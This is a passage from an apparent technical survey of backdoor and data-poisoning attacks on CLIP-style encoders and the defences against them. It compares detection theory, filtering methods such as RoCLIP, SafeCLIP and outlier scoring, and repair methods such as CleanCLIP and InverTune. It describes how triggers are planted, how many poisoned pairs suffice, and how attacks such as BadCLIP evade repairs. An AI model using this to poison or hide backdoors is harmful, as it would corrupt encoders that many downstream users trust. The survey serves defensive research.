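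Two other results come closer to models in use, but both have limitations. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) claims that backdoors in pretrained image classifiers can be undetectable even when the weights are visible. However, the attack leaves the encoder unchanged, and the proof compares the altered classifier with a noise-added version of the original rather than with the published weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers a broader range of networks. As Bogdanov and colleagues describe it, the method relies on a form of program obfuscation that is far from practical, and even models without a backdoor must contain obfuscated circuits.

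So no theorem found in this literature settles whether a backdoor in CLIP's weights could be hidden from every efficient test. Scanners could in principle prevail over attacks on CLIP, but nobody has grounds to promise that they will.

### When an attacker's data look like anyone else's

Suppose 500 online shops use a manufacturer's stock picture of a lamp, all with the same caption. An encoder trained on these pages may learn to match any photo containing that lamp with that caption. If an attacker had instead published the same 500 pages to plant a trigger, the dataset would be identical, and the same training run would produce the same encoder. A test that uses only the data and the weights must give the same result in both cases, so it will either report an attack where there was none or miss a real one.

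This simplifies an argument by Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, an inserted trigger can't be told from a natural feature. They support it with examples rather than a general proof. In one, they pasted hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and kept the correct labels. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the classifier towards "cat". In another, they left the training data unchanged, and adding a tennis ball to a picture still made an ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball". The birthday cake in Conceptual Captions is a similar borderline case for CLIP.

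Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove that a detector with no knowledge of the attacker can't work universally, unless the inputs can take very few different values. They stress that detection can still succeed in specific scenarios, as it does in practice. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports finding in unpoisoned classifiers natural counterparts to most types of inserted backdoor.

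A user who wants both kinds of trigger removed, regardless of who created them, doesn't need to settle the question of intent. But an encoder is supposed to respond to tennis balls, so someone still has to decide when a response to part of a picture is recognition and when it is a fault. That requires knowing what the picture ought to mean. The fault is easy to identify when a checkerboard makes the encoder represent every picture as a basketball, but the hat is harder to judge.

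Defences therefore have to assume something. Khaddaj and colleagues identify four common assumptions and a way for each to fail:

| Assumption | How it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples lie apart from clean ones in the model's internal features | An attacker who knows this keeps them mixed |
| The trigger is small or has a simple form | The attacker uses a larger but plausible object, such as a hat |
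| Poisoned examples don't help the model on clean data | Correctly labelled poisoned examples do help |
| Features that many examples share are enough for good accuracy | Some features that matter occur in only a few examples |

DECREE depends on the second assumption. The filter by Huang and colleagues that looks for isolated image-caption pairs depends on the first.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the dataset. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ of its training examples have that feature. They use an output that measures how confidently the model gives the example's assigned label. The strength of the feature is

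$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

or how much one more example changes the output. A working backdoor has to be strong for at least some $k$, since the output is low with no poisoned examples and high with all of them. If some other feature is stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the weaker one first.

To find the strongest feature without knowing what it looks like, they estimate how much each training example affects the model's output on every other example. They then search for a group of examples that strongly support one another. If the trigger is the strongest feature by a large enough margin and the estimates are accurate enough, the best group consists of exactly the poisoned examples. An exact search is too slow, so the experiments use an approximation.

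The method was tested on CIFAR-10 against eight attacks that poisoned 1.5% to 10% of the data. In all eight cases, removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining brought accuracy on triggered images to within a point of accuracy on clean ones, and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points. In one case, the assumption failed at first. There were so many poisoned examples that a model trained on a random half of the data already learned the trigger fully, so adding another poisoned example made no difference and the measured strength was zero. Training on random 30% subsets fixed this.

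Each experiment required 100,000 small models. Carlini and Terzis needed 100 GPU-hours for one CLIP run on Conceptual Captions, so 100,000 runs on half of that dataset would take about five million GPU-hours. Even then, the method would flag the lamp without showing whether a shop or an attacker had put it there.

### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, conclude that a model can learn a backdoor only if it has room to memorise something irrelevant on top of the correct rule. They measure this room as the model's memorisation capacity, which is the number of separate sets of unusual inputs that the model could label in any way without making a mistake on ordinary data.

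For example, an encoder might represent each picture with two numbers. The first is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the second is 0 in every ordinary picture. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "cat" if the sum is positive. The trigger changes the second number to 1, so a dog with the trigger is (−1, 1), and the attacker labels it "cat". With weights of 1 and 2, the classifier matches all the labels, because cats score 1, dogs score −1, and dogs with the trigger score −1 + 2 = 1.

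A million more ordinary pictures wouldn't help, because their second number is 0, so they place no limit on the second weight. They would help if ordinary dogs also had a second number of 1, because a classifier with the backdoor would then get those dogs wrong, leaving no spare room for the backdoor.

For classifiers with two classes, Manoj and Blum prove that an attack meeting their conditions is impossible if the capacity for the permitted triggers is zero. If the capacity is at least one, the attacker can succeed with a fixed number of poisoned examples, however many clean ones the learner collects. This supports the view that a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data, a question that experiments on CLIP have not settled.

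However, the proof doesn't establish how many poisoned examples would be enough to backdoor CLIP. The sufficient number grows with the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a type of model can label in every possible way. For a network with tens of millions of parameters, the sufficient number would presumably be far larger than the 300 pairs that worked in practice. The proof also assumes that the learner fits every training example perfectly, including the poisoned ones, which CLIP's training doesn't do.

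### When filtering and robust training are the same problem

A developer who suspects poisoned data can try to delete the bad examples or train a model that ignores triggers. Manoj and Blum show that, under certain conditions, the two tasks are nearly equivalent. They measure success by the robust loss, which counts an example as wrong if at least one permitted trigger would make the model mislabel it.

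Going from filtering to robust training is straightforward. Suppose at most a third of the data is poisoned, and a filter keeps nearly all the clean examples and leaves a set on which some classifier has a low robust loss. Minimising the robust loss on that set then gives a classifier that also resists triggers on new data. In the other direction, a classifier that ignores every permitted trigger will disagree with the false label of a poisoned example, so the example can be identified and deleted. This second proof assumes that at most a sixth of the data is poisoned and that the training method tolerates twice the actual share.

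CLIP's poison rates are far below these limits, but the other conditions are harder to meet. The learner must know the full set of permitted triggers in advance, though not which one the attacker chose. Those triggers must leave the true class unchanged, there must be enough clean data, and there must be only two classes. Minimising the robust loss may also take too long, in which case the equivalence holds only in theory.

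Huang and colleagues cite the result as holding under mild assumptions when they argue for filtering CLIP's data. Those assumptions don't look mild for web captions, because a caption isn't a binary label and nobody can list every patch, warp and photo filter an attacker might use. The theorem is a reason to think progress on one problem should help with the other, but it doesn't guarantee that a filtered dataset will produce a clean encoder.

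Developers can also use the same framework to detect poisoning. If training reaches a low robust loss, the resulting classifier is robust. Otherwise, the developer can reject the dataset as corrupted. In a small trial on handwritten digits, the robust loss on the training data rose with the share of poisoned examples, as predicted. The method still needs the list of permitted triggers.

### Why a few mismatched pairs can be enough

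None of these theorems covers matching images to captions, and there appears to be no equivalent for contrastive training. CLIP is so easy to poison partly because of its loss. A pair pushes on the image's embedding in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the encoder gives to the pair's own caption. In the earlier two-picture example, swapping the captions raises the push on the dog photo from 0.119 to 0.881. The push from a pair shrinks as the encoder learns it, so a planted pair keeps pushing hard on the embedding after the encoder has learned the correct pairs, until it learns the planted one too.

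*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) adds the argument that ordinary pairs on one subject resemble each other, so their training updates point in similar directions and add together. Poisoned pairs don't resemble clean ones, and training on them moves the poisoned images away from other images of their kind and the planted captions away from other captions for the target. This would explain why poisoned pairs end up isolated, which Huang and colleagues' filter is designed to detect. The explanation is informal and gives no minimum number of pairs.

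### Guarantees and what they take for granted

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result. Levine and Feizi developed one such defence for ordinary classifiers. It splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and uses the models' most common prediction as the answer. A planted example can affect only the model trained on its part. If 700 of 1,000 models predict "dog" and 300 predict "cat", an attacker needs to change at least 200 predictions, so the answer is safe against 199 planted examples.

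The winning class would have to lead by more than 600 votes to be safe against the 300 poisoned pairs in Carlini and Terzis's experiment. Each of the 1,000 models would also train on only 3,000 of the 3 million pairs in Conceptual Captions, far too few to produce a useful CLIP. Khaddaj and colleagues make the same criticism more generally, saying that the method lowers accuracy a lot and covers only small numbers of poisoned examples. The method also certifies a vote between classes, whereas people who reuse CLIP want a single embedding.

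Recent certificates for CLIP-type encoders cover a stage after the encoder has been trained. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) introduces LeFCert, which certifies classifiers built from a few labelled examples per class when an attacker may have tampered with some of those examples. The certificate doesn't cover the encoder, so if a backdoor makes the encoder embed a dog image containing the trigger as a basketball, LeFCert could correctly certify that tampering with the labelled examples wouldn't change the answer "basketball". No published certificate seems to cover the data used to train a CLIP-type encoder.

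Goldwasser and colleagues offer a guarantee that holds even for a maliciously built model. The user adds random noise to the input many times and averages the outputs, so that two inputs closer than a chosen distance $\sigma$ get nearly the same answer. This would neutralise any trigger much smaller than $\sigma$. But a larger $\sigma$ makes the answers less accurate, and an attacker who knows $\sigma$ can use a bigger trigger. The averaged model also stays accurate only if the correct answers change smoothly with the input.

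They also consider a cryptographic proof that the provider ran the agreed training procedure. Their own attack hides in the random numbers used in training, so the proof must cover those too, for instance by having the client supply them. Training with such a proof takes much more computation than training alone. An encoder that learned a backdoor from poisoned captions would still pass, since the provider followed the procedure exactly.

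| Guarantee | What it protects against | Assumes a clean encoder? |
|---|---|---|
| Voting over separate parts of the data | a limited number of planted training examples | no, it trains new models |
| LeFCert | tampering with a few labelled examples | yes |
| Averaging over noise | triggers smaller than a chosen size | no |
| Proof of training | departures from the agreed procedure | no, but the data may be poisoned |

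Fine-tuning has no such guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes it. A user would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect, so the result limits what one can prove but is not a likely attack.

### What this means for the three senses of "clean"

Only records, such as a matching hash, can prove that an encoder comes unaltered from its stated source. Testing its behaviour isn't enough, because the signature construction shows that queries alone may never reveal an alteration. Records can also cover the training procedure and data, but OpenAI never published CLIP's training data.

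Testing can disprove the claim that an encoder's behaviour is clean, but in practice it can't prove it. A proof by testing would have to cover every possible picture, and at 224 by 224 pixels the number of possible pictures has more than 360,000 digits. If the claim also covers natural triggers, it may be false for every useful encoder. Wang and colleagues found a natural trigger in OpenAI's text encoder and distinguished it from planted ones by the shape of the loss surface. A provable claim has to be restricted to a specified, limited set of triggers. Even then, averaging over noise certifies the averaged system, not the encoder by itself.

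Tests can directly support only the claim that an encoder is clean relative to a task, and only if the user knows which trigger to check for. To check for the yellow square on traffic signs, the user can add it to 3,000 randomly chosen sign photos. If the square never redirects the encoder, its true success rate on that kind of photo is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. But people usually want a clean encoder so they can use it to find an unknown trigger in their photos. They can't test the encoder for that trigger in advance, so they have to rely on evidence that whoever poisoned the photos did not influence the encoder's training.

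## Trials of preventing and removing backdoors

No defense has been proven to protect CLIP's training against backdoors, but developers can make it harder for an encoder to learn from planted image-text pairs, and users can try to repair an encoder they suspect. Developers have the whole training set, including any poison, but usually can't identify any part that is certainly clean. Users have only the finished weights and whatever clean data they can find.

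### Swapping captions during training

*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* introduced RoCLIP, a defence for developers. In every third pass through the data, RoCLIP replaces each image's caption with the one whose embedding is nearest to the image's, chosen from a pool of recent captions about 2% the size of the dataset. An ordinary dog photo is usually paired with another caption about dogs. A dog photo poisoned with a truck caption is also paired with a dog caption, or a random one, because the encoder hasn't yet learned the false association. The other passes use the original captions, since nearest captions are unreliable early in training. RoCLIP also crops, flips, recolours and blurs the images, and replaces or deletes words in the captions.

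In a test on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, targeted poisoning worked on 15 of 16 chosen photos without the defence and on two with it. The defence also cut the ASR of a patch backdoor with 150 planted pairs from 78% to 0%, measured on 300 test images.

Much of this protection may come from the random changes to images and captions. In a smaller experiment on 100,000 pairs, those changes alone cut the patch's ASR from 42.3% to 0.33%, and the caption pool alone cut it to 0.67%. The patch was always in the top left corner, which random cropping often removes, so the changes might be less effective against a trigger that covers the whole image.

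The effect on accuracy is also unclear. In the RoCLIP experiments, linear probes were up to 10 points more accurate than with ordinary CLIP, but the ordinary CLIP had trained without the random changes. In the smaller experiment, adding the pool to the random changes lowered a probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 72.9% to 67.1% and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 9.6% to 6.6%. Swapping captions in every second pass kept the success rate of targeted poisoning at or below 12.5% even when 1% of the data was poisoned, but zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 34.9% to 21.3%.

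### Holding back doubtful pairs

A developer could instead discard pairs whose image and caption don't match. The RoCLIP experiments tested a version of this that measured the match with a CLIP model after one pass of ordinary training. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a threshold strict enough to remove three quarters of the poisoned pairs also removed 44% of the clean ones. CLIP learns the poisoned pairs so quickly that a filter has to be applied before ordinary training starts.

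*Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2024) introduces SafeCLIP, which delays the matching of images with captions. For the first five passes over the training data, the image encoder learns only from images and the text encoder only from captions. Each encoder learns to group similar inputs, so the image encoder groups a cat photo with other cat photos regardless of its caption. SafeCLIP then makes one pass with CLIP's usual loss at about a hundredth of the normal learning rate. This pass loosely aligns the image groups with the caption groups, but is too weak to teach the encoders individual false pairs.

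After this warm-up, SafeCLIP measures the similarity between each image and its caption and fits two bell curves to the scores. If a pair has a probability above 90% of belonging to the curve with the higher average similarity, it goes into the safe set. SafeCLIP treats the rest as risky. It then trains on the safe pairs with the usual loss, and still uses the images and captions from the risky pairs to train their encoders separately. After each pass, it ranks the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the data.

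The slow pass has to be run exactly once. In a test with targeted poisoning, 0.09% of the poisoned pairs entered the safe set after one slow pass. Without a slow pass, 12.28% did, because the encoders had not yet learned to compare images with captions. After two slow passes, 6.8% did, because the encoders had started to learn the poisoned pairs.

On the full Conceptual Captions dataset, Yang and colleagues report that their defence cut the ASR from 100% to 0% for a patch, from 96% to 0% for a warp and from 100% to 0.3% for a blended image. Targeted poisoning succeeded on none of 16 photos, down from 15, although a sample this small is compatible with a true rate of up to 17%. Average accuracy over ten datasets was slightly higher than with ordinary CLIP, and training took about 30% longer. In the same comparison, RoCLIP, an earlier defence by the same three researchers, lost 8 to 10 points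 of accuracy. They had set it to swap captions every second pass to withstand the stronger attacks.

### Removing isolated images

Huang and colleagues, who compared the triggers in training experiments, propose finding the poisoned pairs, deleting them and retraining. They first train CLIP normally on the suspect data so that it learns any backdoor. The embeddings of triggered images then lie close together but far from those of ordinary images.

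These images are isolated because each image is compared with only a random batch of 2,048 pairs. In a full dataset with 230 patched images, each would have 229 near neighbours. At a poison rate of 0.01%, however, a batch contains on average 0.2 poisoned pairs, so a patched image usually has no similar image in its batch, and its nearest neighbours are ordinary images some distance away. An ordinary dog photo usually has a fairly similar image in the batch.

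Let $d_k(q)$ be the distance from an embedding $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the batch, and $N_k(q)$ the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours. The simplified local outlier factor is

$$\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

If the 16th-nearest neighbour of $q$ is at a distance of 1.2, while the same distance for each of its 16 neighbours is only 0.8, the score is 1.5. A score well above 1 means that $q$ lies in a sparser region than its neighbours. A variant called DAO (dimensionality-aware outlier detection) raises the ratio for each neighbour to a power that reflects how quickly the number of points around that neighbour grows with distance. With a power of 5, the score of 1.5 would become 7.6. The two scores performed almost identically on a ResNet-50.

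As the explanation implies, the method fails when poison is common. At a poison rate of 10%, a batch contains about 205 poisoned images, so a poisoned image's 16 nearest neighbours are mostly other poisoned images. DAO's AUC, the chance that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, fell from 99.9% to 65%. Using 256 neighbours restored it to almost 100%.

False alarms matter much less here than in scans of finished models, because a developer can discard some clean images with little harm. To catch 95% of the patched images, DAO would also flag 0.28% of the clean ones, or about 6,400 of 2.3 million, which is roughly 30 clean images for every poisoned one. Many of the outliers are useless anyway, such as the placeholders for deleted images. When Huang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 10% of Conceptual Captions and retrained, clean accuracy fell by at most one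 percentage point.

Scoring the dataset took 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, or about one GPU-hour. This excludes the first training run, which takes about 100 GPU-hours, and the second run on the filtered data. If scoring time grows in proportion to the data, scoring 400 million pairs would take about 170 GPU-hours, much less than training the encoder twice.

### Comparing the three defences

Huang and colleagues also ran RoCLIP and SafeCLIP on their own poisoned datasets, all with a ResNet-50:

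| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, RoCLIP | ASR, SafeCLIP | ASR, outlier filter | AUC, SafeCLIP's filter | AUC, outlier filter (DAO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 83.4% | 99.9% |
| Patch, original captions kept | 95.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% | 0.0% | 46.9% | 97.1% |
| Photo filter | 78.7% | 14.6% | 54.5% | 9.6% | 46.4% | 99.6% |
| Slight warp | 83.8% | 13.4% | 9.4% | 0.5% | 85.8% | 99.9% |
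| Faint Hello Kitty image | 75.9% | 51.4% | 53.6% | 0.6% | 57.0% | 99.9% |
| Three triggers, one target | 79.5% | 2.0% | 32.6% | 0.6% | 81.0% | 99.7% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 74.7% | 13.9% | 30.9% | 15.0% | 78.1% | 98.8% |
| Targeted poisoning | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 81.7% | almost 100% |

The outlier filter brought the ASR below 1% for a periodic pattern and for all but two of these attacks. When Huang and colleagues added a loss that compares images with images and captions with captions during the second training run, the ASR fell to 0.3% or less even for those two.

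These results are far worse for SafeCLIP than those of Yang and colleagues. For the blended trigger, one group measured 0.3% and the other 53.6%. On two of the attacks, SafeCLIP's filter did no better than random guessing (an AUC of 50%).

SafeCLIP can work despite a low AUC, because AUC measures the ranking of the whole dataset, whereas SafeCLIP mainly needs the small group at the top to be free of poison. With the patch, its AUC was only 83.4%, but the attack never worked. The ASRs are therefore stronger evidence against SafeCLIP than the detection scores are.

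Differences in the attacks may explain part of the gap. Yang and colleagues used natural captions and random target classes, while Huang and colleagues used template captions about bananas for most of their backdoors. Hundreds of nearly identical captions may be easier to learn in the one slow pass that SafeCLIP allows, though neither group tested this. For targeted poisoning, Huang and colleagues attacked a single photo, so the result could only be 0% or 100%. They ran SafeCLIP with its published settings and compared it with their own method. SafeCLIP still failed on several triggers when another group chose the attacks, so a developer can't count on it to stop a new one.

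The outlier filter also performed less well with a ViT-B/16 than with a ResNet-50. With the ViT-B/16, DAO's AUC was 84.5% for the blended trigger and 70.8% for the patch with original captions. Huang and colleagues suggest filtering with a ResNet-50 and then training the desired encoder on the remaining data. The filter was also less effective on RedCaps, where the AUC for the ordinary patch was 93.8%.

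### Repairing an encoder with clean pairs

A user who has only the weights can't filter the training data, but can fine-tune the encoder. Fine-tuning with CLIP's usual loss does little to remove a backdoor. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned encoder on 100,000 clean pairs, and the patch's attack success rate stayed at 99.8%, because clean pairs don't contain the patch and so don't train the encoder to ignore it.

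CleanCLIP, their repair method, adds a second loss that compares each image with an altered copy of itself, and each caption with an altered copy of itself. With $\tilde x_i$ and $\tilde y_i$ as the embeddings of the altered copies, it is

$$L_{\text{within}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(x_i^\top\tilde x_i/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(x_i^\top\tilde x_j/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(y_i^\top\tilde y_i/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(y_i^\top\tilde y_j/\tau)}\right]$$

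CleanCLIP minimises a weighted sum of a within-modality loss and the usual loss. Bansal and colleagues reason that a backdoor depends on an association between a visual pattern and a caption, so learning about images without captions should weaken it. The within-modality loss alone cut the patch's attack success rate (ASR) to 0.9%, but zero-shot accuracy fell from 19.1% to 13.1% because the two encoders became less aligned. With both losses, the ASR was 10.5% and accuracy was 18.1%. The similarity between an image and its copy with a blended trigger rose from 0.19 to about 0.72, close to the 0.8 of an unpoisoned encoder.

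CleanCLIP also reduced the attack success rate on OpenAI's ResNet-50 after the model had been poisoned by fine-tuning. With 250,000 clean pairs, the rate fell from 94.6% to 17%, and accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%.

The repair depends on its data being free of poison. When Bansal and colleagues used the same two losses to train an encoder from scratch on poisoned data, the ASR stayed above 88% for three of four triggers. The repair also depends on the amount of clean data. With 10,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the patch's ASR after repair was 53%. Bansal and colleagues took these pairs from a copy of Conceptual Captions that they assumed was clean. That dataset contains the 798 birthday-cake pictures, so a random sample of 100,000 pairs would include about 30 of them. Repair with such a sample can weaken a planted checkerboard trigger, but it would reinforce the cake if the cake is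 a natural trigger.

A user who needs only a classifier can take the simpler option of retraining the image encoder on labelled images. When Bansal and colleagues did this with 50,000 ImageNet photos, the ASR fell to 0.2% or less for all four triggers. However, retraining the encoder gives up most of the savings from reusing a frozen one.

### Repairs against BadCLIP

Sun, Li and colleagues, in *InverTune* (2026), measured how well Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP survives such repairs. They poisoned OpenAI's ResNet-50 by fine-tuning, chose "mushroom" as the target and compared several repairs, including their own. CleanerCLIP and PAR are two other published methods. The table shows the ASR on ImageNet for five of their six attacks:

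| Repair | Patch | Blended image | Warp | BadEncoder | BadCLIP | Clean accuracy after BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 96.4% | 96.2% | 80.1% | 98.4% | 58.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.7% | 64.1% | 58.4% | 19.7% | 86.0% | 54.2% |
| CleanCLIP | 4.6% | 52.4% | 25.0% | 5.2% | 75.2% | 54.2% |
| CleanerCLIP | 3.9% | 11.4% | 10.9% | 0.2% | 21.2% | 51.7% |
| PAR | 6.0% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 17.8% | 51.0% |
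| InverTune | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 55.3% |

CleanCLIP left three quarters of BadCLIP's triggered images with the attacker's label. It also did much worse against the blended and warped triggers than Bansal and colleagues had found, with attack success rates of 52.4% and 25.0% instead of 9.8% and 0.1%. Bansal and colleagues had concluded that patch triggers are harder to remove than triggers spread over the picture, but Sun and colleagues found the opposite. Bansal and colleagues had trained small encoders from scratch on poisoned data, while Sun and colleagues altered an encoder that was already trained, so a repair that works on one kind of backdoored encoder may not work on the other.

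InverTune works in three steps. It first searches for faint noise that makes the encoder misclassify as many images as possible, without choosing the wrong class in advance. In a backdoored encoder, this noise tends to push images towards the attacker's target. InverTune therefore takes the class whose share of the predictions rises most:

$$y_t=\arg\max_y\big(P_{\text{noise}}(y)-P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big)$$

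If the model classifies 0.1% of ordinary images and 60% of the noisy ones as mushrooms, InverTune treats mushroom as the backdoor's suspected target class. It then reconstructs a trigger for that class, much as the searches for backdoors do, and finds the neurons that respond most differently to images with and without the trigger. It fine-tunes only those neurons so that they respond alike to both, while keeping the encoder's similarities between ordinary images and captions about the same.

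Sun and colleagues used 50,000 ImageNet images for InverTune, a tenth of the number used for the other repairs, and its last step needs only a batch of 64. Because it changes few neurons, InverTune also preserved more accuracy against BadCLIP than any other repair in the table.

The first step works only if the target is among the classes that the user checks, which it always is when both the attack and the repair use ImageNet. The noise must also exploit the backdoor before any other weakness. Sun and colleagues offer a theorem that it will, but they assume that moving towards the target is the most efficient way to mislead the encoder, which is most of what they need to prove. If an encoder has a strong natural trigger, InverTune might identify the wrong class as the target.

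*Neural Antidote* (2025) introduced class-wise prompt tuning, which reconstructs a trigger and then adjusts the text prompt for each class so that triggered images no longer match the attacker's class best. The reported attack success rate averages 0.39% over seven attacks. Because the method changes only the prompts, the image encoder still maps triggered images to the attacker's embedding. The method therefore protects a zero-shot classifier that uses the new prompts, but not a linear probe, search index or chat model built on the same image encoder.

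### Attackers who know the defence

BadCLIP is the most informative test of these defenses because it was designed with knowledge of CleanCLIP and largely defeated it. Defenders ran less demanding tests on their own methods.

In a test of RoCLIP, the attacker chose classes that look alike, for example by pairing a dog photo with cat captions, so that the nearest captions in the pool might already be about cats. RoCLIP still worked, but the test covered only targeted poisoning on eight pairs of classes.

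Yang and colleagues considered an attacker who puts the trigger on real pictures of the target class and keeps their captions, hoping that the model will learn the trigger during SafeCLIP's image-only training. This is an obvious way to try to get around SafeCLIP, since the captions fit the pictures. After the warm-up, 94.5% of these pictures were in the risky set, and the attack never worked on a linear probe. That result is hard to reconcile with the 19.9% success rate that Huang and colleagues measured for almost the same kind of poison in zero-shot classification. Yang and colleagues also argue that SafeCLIP would resist a second attack, which plants blends of two pictures, but they report no experiment.

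Huang and colleagues let the attacker add the outlier score of the poisoned images to CLIP's training loss. The filter still detected the poison, and its AUC rose from 99.86% to 100%. They acknowledge that an attacker who only plants data can't change the loss. The test doesn't cover a more realistic attacker, who would vary the planted pairs until they scored low on the attacker's own CLIP model. The six attacks in Sun and colleagues' main comparison all predate InverTune, so none was designed to evade it.

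### What a low success rate after repair shows

In all of these trials, the researchers measured the ASR with the trigger they had planted. A result near zero shows only that this trigger no longer works, and the results for CleanCLIP give a concrete reason for caution about others. Bansal and colleagues repaired the same poisoned encoders with 100,000 pairs from either of two caption datasets:

| Clean data | ASR, patch | ASR, blended image |
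|---|---|---|
| COCO | 29.3% | 0% |
| SBU Captions | 2.5% | 19.7% |

The COCO repair appeared to remove the backdoor completely when tested with the blended image, but the patch still worked on nearly a third of images. Success against one trigger is therefore weak evidence of success against another, even with the same method and data.

Repairs that reconstruct a trigger and then train the encoder to ignore it could also miss a second backdoor with a different target if the search finds only the first. Methods that retrain the whole encoder don't target a particular trigger, but they removed less of the BadCLIP backdoor.

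A user with a suspect encoder can't run even the researchers' test, because only the attacker knows the trigger. The user can check that accuracy is still acceptable and that a scanner finds nothing new, but an encoder could pass both checks with its backdoor intact. In a harder trial, one group would plant several backdoors in an encoder, and another would repair it without knowing how many there were. The first group could then test every trigger, including any that the second group missed.

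## Pretrained encoders as the clean reference in other defences

Users can compare a suspect dataset or model with an encoder they trust, even when they don't know the trigger and so can't test an encoder for it. Many defences do this with CLIP or another public encoder, often to protect an ordinary image classifier. These defences usually depend on the assumption that the public encoder is clean, which no test described so far can prove.

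### How CLIP can sort a poisoned dataset

CGD (CLIP-Guided backdoor Defense) is a method for a developer who has trained a classifier on labelled images from an outside source and suspects that some are poisoned. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, use CLIP as a zero-shot classifier to score how badly each label $y$ fits its image $x$:

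$$S_{\text{CLIP}}(x,y)=-\log p_{\text{CLIP}}(y\mid x)$$

A second score comes from applying the same formula to the suspect classifier after only five passes through the data. A classifier learns a trigger quickly, so at that stage it is often unusually confident about the poisoned images.

Suppose the attacker adds a yellow square to a dog photo and labels it "airplane". CLIP gives "airplane" a probability of 0.002, so the score is $-\log 0.002 = 6.2$. A correctly labelled dog photo whose label has a probability of 0.9 scores 0.1. The suspect classifier has learned the trigger and gives "airplane" a probability of 0.99, for a score of 0.01. The poisoned photo therefore stands out because its score is high under CLIP and low under the classifier.

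CGD ranks all images on each score. It puts an image in the suspicious set if the image is in the top 10% for CLIP or the bottom 10% for the classifier. It puts an image in the clean set if the image is outside both the top 20% for CLIP and the bottom 20% for the classifier. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the suspicious set holds between 5,000 and 10,000 images. At a 5% poison rate, 2,500 images are poisoned, so at least half of the suspicious set is harmless.

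The developer then fine-tunes the classifier with three losses. The first trains it on the clean set as usual. The other two apply to the suspicious set, which CLIP helped to select. One lowers the probability of the given label, and the other pulls the classifier's predictions towards CLIP's. Lowering the probability of "airplane" for the dog photo doesn't give the classifier the right label, but CLIP's prediction does. Using CLIP's predictions reduced the average ASR after repair from 53.5% to 0.1%.

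### Results, and a task that CLIP can't judge

On CIFAR-10, CGD cut the mean ASR over 11 attacks from 97.2% to 0.2%, while clean accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.2%. The best of eight earlier defences left an ASR of 20.3%. CGD took less than three minutes once the developer had trained the suspect classifier. On three other datasets, the mean ASR after the defence was 1% or less.

Xu and colleagues also sorted the data with one score at a time. The table shows the ASR that remained for four kinds of attack:

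| Score used | Fixed trigger | Trigger that varies by image | Trigger with correct labels | False labels, images unchanged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP only | 0.6% | 4.7% | 46.4% | 3.6% | 13.8% |
| Suspect classifier only | 1.0% | 57.7% | 1.3% | 38.7% | 25.1% |
| Both | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

CLIP does not flag a triggered airplane image labelled "airplane", because the label matches the image, but the classifier's confidence early in training reveals the trigger. When the trigger varies from image to image, the classifier's score is much less useful and the defence depends mainly on CLIP.

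That dependence caused the one clear failure in a test on 17 datasets. CLIP classified only 13.4% of the SVHN house numbers correctly, barely better than guessing among ten digits. On this dataset, the BPP attack, whose trigger varies by image, kept an ASR of 100%. The ASR of two other attacks fell to 0.1% and 8.6%, presumably because the classifier's score was enough to detect them.

Replacing the judge helped. With a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, which classified 27.7% of the digits correctly, BPP's ASR fell to 15.2%. With one trained on LAION-2B, which reached 38.8%, it fell to 2.6%. (Xu and colleagues name the LAION-2B model as CGD's standard judge, so the test on 17 datasets evidently used another one, probably OpenAI's original.)

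Low accuracy matters less when there are many classes. On Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photo was taken, CLIP's accuracy was 17.2%, but no attack's ASR stayed above 9.7%. A random guess among 211 countries is right 0.5% of the time, so CLIP's answers still carried a lot of information.

For specialised images, an adapted encoder may be a better reference than the original CLIP but harder to trust. On tissue slides with two classes, the original CLIP was right 52.3% of the time and left BPP with an ASR of 69.5%. PubMedCLIP, which is adapted to medical images, was right 62.7% of the time and reduced the ASR to 6.1%. But a developer who uses an adapted checkpoint cannot compare it with OpenAI's file and has to trust whoever adapted it.

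### A judge with its own backdoor

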